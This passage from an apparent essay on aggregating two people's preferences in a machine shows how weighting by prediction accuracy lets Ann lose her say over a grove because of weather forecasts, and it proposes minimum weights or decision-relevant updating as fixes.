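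The rule can still treat Ann unfairly, because her weight applies to everything she values. Suppose the machine also observes the weather, and each day Bob assigns a probability of 0.6 to what actually happens, while Ann assigns it 0.5. After 30 days the ratio of their weights is 1.2³⁰, or about 237 to 1. Ann would lose nearly all her say over the grove because she is slightly worse at forecasting the weather, which has no bearing on how much the spirits should matter. This is especially a problem for people whose most important variables make no predictions, since those variables can never help them regain the weight they lose on other subjects.

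Ann's agreement to the arrangement is a poor defence of the result. She agreed because she expected her own predictions to do better, and Bob agreed because he expected the same of his, so their unanimity is as spurious as that of the two men before the duel. The designers could guarantee each person a minimum weight, or adjust weights only for predictions that bear on the decision. Ann and Bob would each expect to lose a little from either change, but Ann could no longer lose her say over the grove because of predictions about the weather.
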